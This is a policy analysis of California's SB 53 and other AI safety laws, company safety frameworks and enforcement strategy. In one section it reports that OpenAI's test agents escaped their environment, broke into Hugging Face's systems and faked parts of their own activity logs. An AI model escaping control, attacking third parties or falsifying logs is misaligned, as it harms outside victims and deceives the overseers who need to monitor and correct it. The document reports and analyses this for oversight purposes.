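SB 1047 would have limited this problem by requiring a protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. California could still do something similar under SB 53. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one choice the state faces in implementing the law is how detailed a framework must be. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

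Another California law, AB 2013, suggests that companies disclose very different amounts when a state leaves the level of detail open. It requires developers to describe the data they used to train their models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's response as a short document with high-level statements, including one that it also uses synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services. Anthropic's was the most detailed.

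Several frameworks became vaguer around when SB 53 passed. In August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In September DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but it removed a numerical example from one threshold. That threshold had referred to AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates, and now refers to a substantial speedup from historical rates.

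xAI's revision of June 2026 is the most suggestive. Until then, its standard for releasing a model included a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The new version says that xAI applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. "Systemic risk" is a term from the EU AI Act. A weak but measurable limit gave way to legal language that nobody outside the company can check.

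The timing doesn't prove that the laws caused any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI had already loosened many commitments while frameworks were voluntary. xAI may also have had a more immediate reason for its changes in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones on hacking. The final framework, a month later, left those thresholds out. Meta added 57 commitments after SB 53 took effect, even though it had an incentive to make fewer, because each could in principle expose it to a fine.

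### The reasons companies gave

Microsoft is the only company in Zhu's collection that openly connected a weaker promise to the law. In its first framework, it promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both require a review once a year. This is a clear case of a legal minimum leading a company to weaken a stricter commitment to match it, but the commitment was minor, and Microsoft may still hold the discussion more often.

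Anthropic made its largest revision the same month, with a different explanation. In its first framework, in 2023, it committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It still promised to pause training, but only if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise too. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it.

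Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could still achieve in the current environment, and that the whole industry needed to deal with the larger risks together. Its announcement also mentioned that the political climate had turned against regulation. That fits the bargaining theory, in which companies offer less as a law becomes less likely, though competition alone could also explain the change.

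Fear of SB 53 is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic already had a separate compliance framework by December, so it could probably have left its pause commitment in the older document without much added legal risk. The drawback of having two documents is that a developer can put cautious, general language in the one the state enforces and keep its more impressive promises in the other. When Anthropic moved its detailed plans for security audits into the compliance framework, they became a general statement that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed.

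OpenAI and DeepMind also took competition into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that ties its safeguards to those of its rivals, and it listed the clause in its changelog. DeepMind's September 2025 version lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, clauses like these can lead the others to lower theirs.

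Meta changed its response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", according to its changelog. The full text still requires evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. A company with good safeguards could reasonably see the change as a correction, since the old wording seemed to rule out releasing a model even after the company had made it safe.

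By mid-2026, the heads of several companies were again talking about slowing down. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, and DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But every proposal required companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify.

### Why outsiders can't tell whether safety improved

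Changes in a developer's written commitments may not match changes in its safety work. Meta's 57 new commitments might describe new work, or tests that its staff had been running for years without writing them down. A developer that replaced every "will" with "may" in its commitments could have increased its testing budget at the same time.

AI developers still keep their spending and staffing figures internal. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its survey helps somewhat, but xAI stopped answering it in 2026, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond either.

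Companies sometimes disclose practices that readers couldn't learn about from their frameworks. In its response to the index, OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. SB 53's summaries of internal risks should help officials spot such cases, but the law exempts those summaries from public records requests. In 2027, California will publish its first summary of incident reports, without company names.

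There is also no good comparison group of companies unaffected by California's SB 53. Naver, a South Korean company that the law probably doesn't cover, also weakened far more commitments than it strengthened in 2026. That hints at causes other than SB 53, but Naver is a single company, and South Korea's own AI law took effect that January. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have no second version in Zhu's collection, so they can't serve as a comparison, even though some of them may be too small for SB 53 or may not train large enough models.

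The three periods also overlap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, the year of the Paris deadline, the start of the EU's duties and the signing of SB 53. The threat of regulation continued after January 2026, since Illinois's law had yet to pass and federal bills were still to come. A developer revising its framework in the summer of 2026 had to consider one law that already applied to it, two that soon would and several bills that might never pass.

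## How the first AI laws performed when tested

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by not following the company's own published framework. That summer, an attack by OpenAI's AI agents tested the law's requirement to report incidents.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level defined in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Midas Project alleged that this level required safeguards against misalignment, in case a model works against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

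The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the listed safeguards include protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use inside OpenAI. The list sets no further condition. But the risk description in the next column refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

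OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Calvin.

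The critics' reading fits the wording better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, before the dispute, also took High cybersecurity capability to be "probably" enough to trigger the safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High capability, so the cybersecurity row would add little on OpenAI's reading. But the overlap also makes it plausible that OpenAI had the combination in mind all along.

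Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for that, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The other evidence was mixed. Government testers found that the model was still making progress on hacking tasks after tens of hours, but it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks.

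OpenAI also handled two uncertainties about the model in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no firm evidence of that autonomy.

If the critics are right, OpenAI's account makes a violation look likely. The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this wasn't adequate for the safeguards report its framework describes. A court would still have to decide whether the internal use was "large-scale". SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, but it doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

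California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no action on the allegation by early December 2026. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Bonta said the office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The office may have investigated privately and found no violation, or it may not have investigated.

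The Midas Project raised a similar complaint about Google that month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February it released an upgraded version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its evaluations of that model still applied, then said it had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on a new model. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but it lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides which changes are substantial enough.

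### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in a closed environment when they escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

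| What the developer must report | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm near this scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury |
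| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Debatable |

The last category leaves out deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law therefore excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the "behavior" in the statute is deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability. METR, one of two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception that the exception doesn't cover.

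The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacking another company without their developer noticing is at least relevant evidence of that. So the emergency office's conclusion seems right for the first three categories and open to challenge for the fourth. The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

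Legislators had narrowed the definition of an incident before they passed the bill. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment limiting some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments made loss of control count only if it caused death or bodily injury. Without that condition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office had described the bill as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control".

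Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. This partly explains her complaint that nobody could tell whether companies were complying. If the thresholds are so high that developers rarely have anything to report, it is hard to tell from a lack of reports whether they are obeying the law.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

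Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's final text mostly supports him on reporting.

| | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable if a model acts on its own, other than at a user's request, and this demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm |
| Failure of safety controls | Reportable if a model deceives its developer and the other conditions apply | Reportable if the failure is critical and demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm |
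| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general |

An incident could count under SB 1047 even if no one was hurt. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, so they were acting on their own in the bill's sense. OpenAI's controls had also failed. The company could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without increasing it, but that would have been difficult when its agents were loose on the internet with stolen passwords.

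SB 1047 would have done less to prevent the attack. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The state could have argued that testing hacking agents in an insecure environment wasn't reasonable. The bill's duties on security and reasonable care applied even before training, but it's unclear whether they would have led OpenAI to build a more secure test environment.

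The 72-hour deadline might have helped more. It ran from when a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity had met the bill's definition, the attorney general would have received a report weeks before the attack, though the office would still have had to understand it and act quickly.

In response to the criticism, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature can amend that definition at any time, as it can any law.

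In late July, after the attack became public, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still strong but that the work wasn't finished.

### What brought the facts out

The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to the FBI, so OpenAI had little reason to expect its role to stay secret. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable law required OpenAI to tell the public what its models had done.

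OpenAI later voluntarily published its own account, presented technical details at a security conference, and let METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigate. But it limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

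Voluntary disclosure also missed at least one incident. Agents hijacked a German website in May, and OpenAI hadn't made the incident public when Reuters later linked the company to them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own after the Hugging Face attack, so one company's disclosure may have encouraged others, or made them worry that someone else would reveal their incidents first.

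State officials meanwhile threatened OpenAI under laws that were not about frontier AI. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). None of their states is among the three with a frontier AI law. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it could test them safely.

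Later that month, OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also promised to give authorities a technical report and publish its findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Slowing development is expensive, so the response went beyond disclosure. Fear of the attorneys general may have contributed, but OpenAI was also preparing to go public and had investors to reassure.

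Requests without legal force got less from OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar asked the company for logs of the incidents, and after it replied on 31 August, he complained that it had "failed to release" them. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, which a company can't simply decline. Alabama's attorney general announced one on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California had served its own by early October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

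SB 53's duty to report incidents therefore produced none of these disclosures. The law could still have influenced OpenAI indirectly, because hiding the attack would have given legislators a strong reason to lower the threshold.

### The enforcement record

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it controlled its experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The second allegation is close to the question that the outside researchers had agreed not to examine.

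The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other laws, so the state could still use SB 53 to support its case. But as of 6 December 2026, the state had announced no lawsuit or fine directly under SB 53.

The same safeguards may matter in both of OpenAI's disputes. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), some experts questioned after the attack whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment protections that the Midas Project had said were missing in February. If it hadn't, the state might have a case under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its framework, even though the attack wasn't reportable. An early ruling on the February allegation could have settled, five months before the attack, what the framework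 required.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only after the attack. The requests for information it sent that August can lead to enforcement, but they aren't findings that a company broke the law.

California's choice of older laws bears on the worry that a minimum becomes a ceiling. The laws against unfair competition and public nuisance are broad, and neither depends on SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. If the state wins, developers will know that they can be held liable for careless testing even if they meet every reporting duty in SB 53.

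## Can advocates enact a minimum and keep a threat above it?

A company can face a binding minimum and a pending threat at the same time. OpenAI has to obey SB 53 and also prepare for amendments to it, bills in Congress and new laws in other states. But winning a first law may make a second harder to win, because legislators can claim to have solved the problem, volunteers can move on to other causes, and opponents can ask for time to see how the law works. The first law may also help if it creates a regulator that wants better powers, reports that show what is going wrong, and a text that legislators can strengthen by changing a few words.

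### The laws that followed SB 53

There is some evidence from the states that passing one law makes the next easier to pass. Within ten months of the signing of California's SB 53, New York and Illinois also had frontier AI laws, and Illinois's law requires outside audits, which California's does not. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, and CSIS sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government was opposing state regulation.

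But copying can also weaken a law. According to ARI, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The version that takes effect in 2027 follows California's pattern instead.

State laws also give companies a reason to want a federal one. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two Republican sponsors of a federal bill, offered it partly to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. A company that would prefer no regulation may accept one federal law to escape several state ones, so each new state law can make the federal threat more credible.

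### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, about a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls the company the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

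OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition is broader than SB 53's in one way, because it would cover a loss of control that hurt nobody. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover an agent that escaped onto a rented server and reached nobody's private data.

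OpenAI's request fits the theory of forestalling, since a company that expects some amendment has good reason to propose one it can accept. Legislators had held a critical hearing 11 days earlier, and 15 state attorneys general had written to the company. The attack probably did more to change OpenAI's position than SB 53 did. Still, because a law already existed, OpenAI was arguing about which incidents the law should cover. Otherwise, it might have offered another voluntary promise.

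### Penalties that rise when a company resists

Legislators can also write the threat into the same law as the minimum. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of penalties. Regulators begin at the bottom with persuasion, which should settle most cases. If a company doesn't cooperate, they send a warning, then seek fines, then prosecute, and finally suspend or revoke its license. When the company starts to cooperate, they move back down.

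Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that companies break rules for different reasons. A regulator that punishes every mistake makes companies that are willing to comply resentful, while one that only persuades lets unwilling companies take advantage. Starting gently and escalating works for both, even if the regulator can't tell them apart at first. A severe penalty at the top also makes persuasion more effective, because companies know what refusing could lead to.

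They also recommended enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and breaking them is an offense. SB 53 is similar but doesn't require the regulator's approval. It also has almost no pyramid of escalating penalties, since the only penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, had more enforcement steps, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A developer that broke its reporting duties could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Department could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. Defying a suspension could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime. But the suspension depended on how dangerous the model was,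 whereas in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid it would depend on how the company had behaved.

A company can exploit the gentle steps at the bottom of a pyramid. Suppose a developer saves $30 million a year by skipping tests. The regulator sends a warning after the first year, imposes a $10 million fine after the second, and will suspend the developer's models after the third. The developer can ignore the warning, pay the fine and start testing in the third year, having gained $50 million. To prevent this, the regulator has to escalate faster or set later penalties high enough to cancel the earlier savings.

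The regulator must also be able to see whether a company is cooperating. Factories in Short and Toffel's study kept their promises more often under close inspection but less often after explicit threats, so an enforcement pyramid without inspectors would probably work poorly.

### A voluntary target with an automatic rule behind it

Escalation in a pyramid depends on an official's judgment. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, model a threat that takes effect automatically. In their model, farms pollute a lake, and officials can measure the pollution in the lake but not what each farm adds to it. The policy works like this:

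1. Officials announce a target for the lake and promise to do nothing if the farms meet it.
2. Each farm decides how much to clean up that year.
3. Officials measure the lake. If pollution is above the target, they spend the money to learn each farm's costs and impose a permanent tax.
4. If the farms have met the target, the same threat applies again the next year.

The last step is essential because the farms would have no reason to keep cleaning up if the threat ended once they had met the target.

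Each farm pays the tax on all pollution in the lake above a cutoff, at a rate just high enough to bring the lake down to the target. The cutoff determines whether the threat works. Suppose a single farm causes 100 units of pollution, the target is 60, and meeting it costs the farm $100,000 a year. The tax is $5,000 a unit.

If the cutoff is also 60, the farm should ignore the target. It saves $100,000 in the first year, then cleans up once the tax begins and owes nothing. With a cutoff of 58, a farm that has missed the target once pays for two units every year, even after it has cleaned up. For a farm that discounts the future at 10% a year, those endless payments of $10,000 are worth $100,000 today, exactly what it saved by waiting. With any lower cutoff, the farm does better to meet the target voluntarily. In general, the condition is

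cutoff < target − *r* × *C* / *t*,

where *r* is the discount rate, *C* is the yearly cost of meeting the target and *t* is the tax per unit.

Now suppose two identical farms share the lake. If they split the work, each has to cut 20 units, at a cost of $50,000 a year. A farm that cut all 40 units alone would pay $200,000, because each extra unit costs more than the last. With a cutoff of 58, a farm under the tax pays $60,000 a year, including the cleanup, so if neither farm expects the other to act, neither will. Officials could lower the cutoff to below 26, which makes the tax so heavy that either farm would rather do all the work than pay it. But then one farm can leave all the work to the other, and the cleanup costs twice as much as it would if they split it.

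Segerson and Wu solve both problems by making the tax retroactive. If the farms miss the target, they owe the tax for the first year as well. Officials can then return the cutoff to 60. Each farm gains by cutting 20 units whatever its neighbor does, because cutting each unit costs at most the $5,000 it would save in tax. The farms meet the target, so officials never have to impose the tax or study anyone's costs. Segerson and Wu find that threatening to reduce a subsidy would work the same way.

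The European Commission's 1998 deal with carmakers lacked this automatic step, since a missed target led only to a proposal for a law.

An AI law could use a target that officials can check. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A statute could make audits compulsory for any developer that missed such a deadline, and charge it for each month it had gone without an audit. It would be better to apply the rule to each company separately than to the whole industry, since one developer can't hire an auditor for another.

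Segerson and Wu assume that officials will carry out the threat, but legislators can't guarantee that their successors will do so. The design's effectiveness also depends on its target, and it is much easier to verify that a company has hired an auditor than that it has made a model safe.

### Federal bills and state laws

Advocates have had to decide how much a federal law is worth if it makes states give up their own. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, and the leading ones would have faced audits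 twice a year.

Brad Carson of ARI said the draft bill turned the existing floor of state laws into a "federal ceiling". House Democrats rejected the bill within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), although three of its six sponsors were Democrats.

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. It displaced fewer kinds of state law, but with no end date. By December, Trahan had revised it to let stronger state laws stand, and two other proposals also let them stand.

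| Proposal | Outside checks | Main federal powers | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Audits twice a year | Fines of up to $1 million a day | No laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yearly audits, and continuous assessment of the largest developers | Temporary suspension of dangerous models | Displaces laws on catastrophic risk, with no end date |
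| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Stronger laws stand |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval before an advanced model's release | Stronger laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, and blocking dangerous models | Stronger laws stand |

None of these is law. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

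The terms improved a lot in six months, but a proposal is easier to strengthen than a law. Sponsors offered to displace state laws partly to win votes from people who dislike regulation. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer.

### Four strategies compared

Advocates can hold out for a strong bill, accept a weak one, trade state laws for federal duties, or seek a minimum that tightens on a schedule. Suppose a strong law is worth 10 for each year in force and a weak one 4, and a strong law normally has a 20% chance of passing at the start of each year. These are the expected totals over ten years:

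| Strategy | Prospects for a strong law | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out | 20% chance each year | 64 |
| Accept a weak law | Still 20% each year | 79 |
| Accept a weak law | Falls to 5% each year | 54 |
| Accept federal duties worth 6 and bar state laws for good | 5% each year, from Congress alone | 70 |
| The same, but bar state laws for only three years | 5% each year, then 20% | 78 |
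| Pass a weak law that becomes strong after three years | The change takes effect | 82 |
| The same | Legislators cancel the change and pass nothing else | 40 |

### Holding out for a strong bill

ARI and the groups that joined its September letter are close to this position at the federal level. They call their demands, which include binding standards and independent audits, the "minimum threshold" for a federal law. They lose less by refusing a weaker bill than they would have two years ago, because the state laws apply in the meantime.

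Holding out for a stronger bill works if the bills on offer improve faster than the danger grows. The scandals and accidents of 2026 improved them, but advocates can't count on that. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after SB 1047 was vetoed, the next round of state bills concentrated on transparency and dropped some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. Advocates who hold out can also get nothing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

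Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, raise a problem that the table leaves out. They argue that governments need years to build the institutions to govern very powerful AI, so society can't wait until such systems exist to start. A strong law passed in 2030 might achieve little at first if nobody had been trained to enforce it.

### Accepting a weak minimum now

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute favors starting with transparency. He argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that compulsory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. In the example, accepting a weak law is better than holding out unless the weak law cuts the yearly chance of a strong one by more than half, to less than about 10%. A drop that large is possible, because experiments on voluntary programs suggest that modest measures can satisfy many people who would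 otherwise demand more.

ARI accepts SB 53 as a good first step for a state but calls it "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. ARI objects to four gaps:

- **Verification.** Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- **Standards.** A company could state in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.
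- **Updating.** California passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend the law fairly easily, but Congress may take years even when most members agree on a change.
- **Emergencies.** A company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under the law to reduce it.

Bailey's argument and ARI's are compatible as long as the law stays at state level, because a weak state law leaves other states free to do more. Even Newsom said that California's SB 53 "does a little, not enough". A weak federal law that overrides state laws removes the easiest route to a stronger one.

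### Trading state laws for federal duties

Obernolte favors this bargain, and so did Trahan until the latest revision. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also drafted a bill in September that would have paired a duty of care and the power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. In July, when the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state frontier laws, the advocacy group Public Knowledge backed it in an announcement posted by Capitol Releases. Two months later, the group signed ARI's letter asking Congress to preserve the states' right to go further.

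The bargain works only if the federal duties start before the state ones stop and a federal agency can tighten the federal duties later. The July bill did fairly well on the second condition, since a new Commerce official could set minimum requirements for frameworks. That official could also raise the thresholds for coverage, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them if dangerous models became cheaper to train. The bill did worse on timing. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the private audit market meant to replace them would take years to set up.

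Carson also objected that the July bill had no end date, and the example suggests that this matters a great deal. Compared with accepting a weak law and keeping the threat of a strong one, barring state laws for three years loses almost nothing if Congress lets the ban expire, while barring them permanently loses about 9 of the 79 points.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers shows how an enacted minimum can weaken the threat of stricter rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the text, which leaked in October, would have displaced state frontier laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. To block a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court. Hashim considers the draft better than the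 FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

A ban on state rules can also outlast the federal duties that justified it. In 2025, Congress cut the fines for missing fuel economy standards to zero but kept the federal ban on states setting their own standards. An AI law could prevent this with a clause that restores the states' powers if Congress or the administration stops enforcing the federal duties.

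### Enacting a minimum that tightens on schedule

Illinois has already chosen a version of this strategy. Its safety law begins in 2027 and its audits begin in 2028, which gives companies time to prepare and gives advocates a stricter rule without another vote. ARI wants a more flexible version, in which a federal agency could change which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report.

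A law with scheduled later stages works only if companies expect those stages to take effect. In the example, the scheduled law beats holding out if the change has at least a 58% chance of taking effect. The most likely failure is that the agency or the standards aren't ready and legislators postpone the deadline, as happened with the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

In 1984 Congress ordered the EPA to write treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages. If the agency missed the final deadline, in May 1990, companies could no longer put the remaining untreated waste in landfills. Industry therefore had a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency issued the last of them on time. Similarly, if officials missed a deadline for writing audit standards, an AI law could bar developers from releasing new frontier models until the standards were finished. But legislators might find that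 penalty too disruptive to use, as they did when the Clean Air Act threatened to close the car industry.
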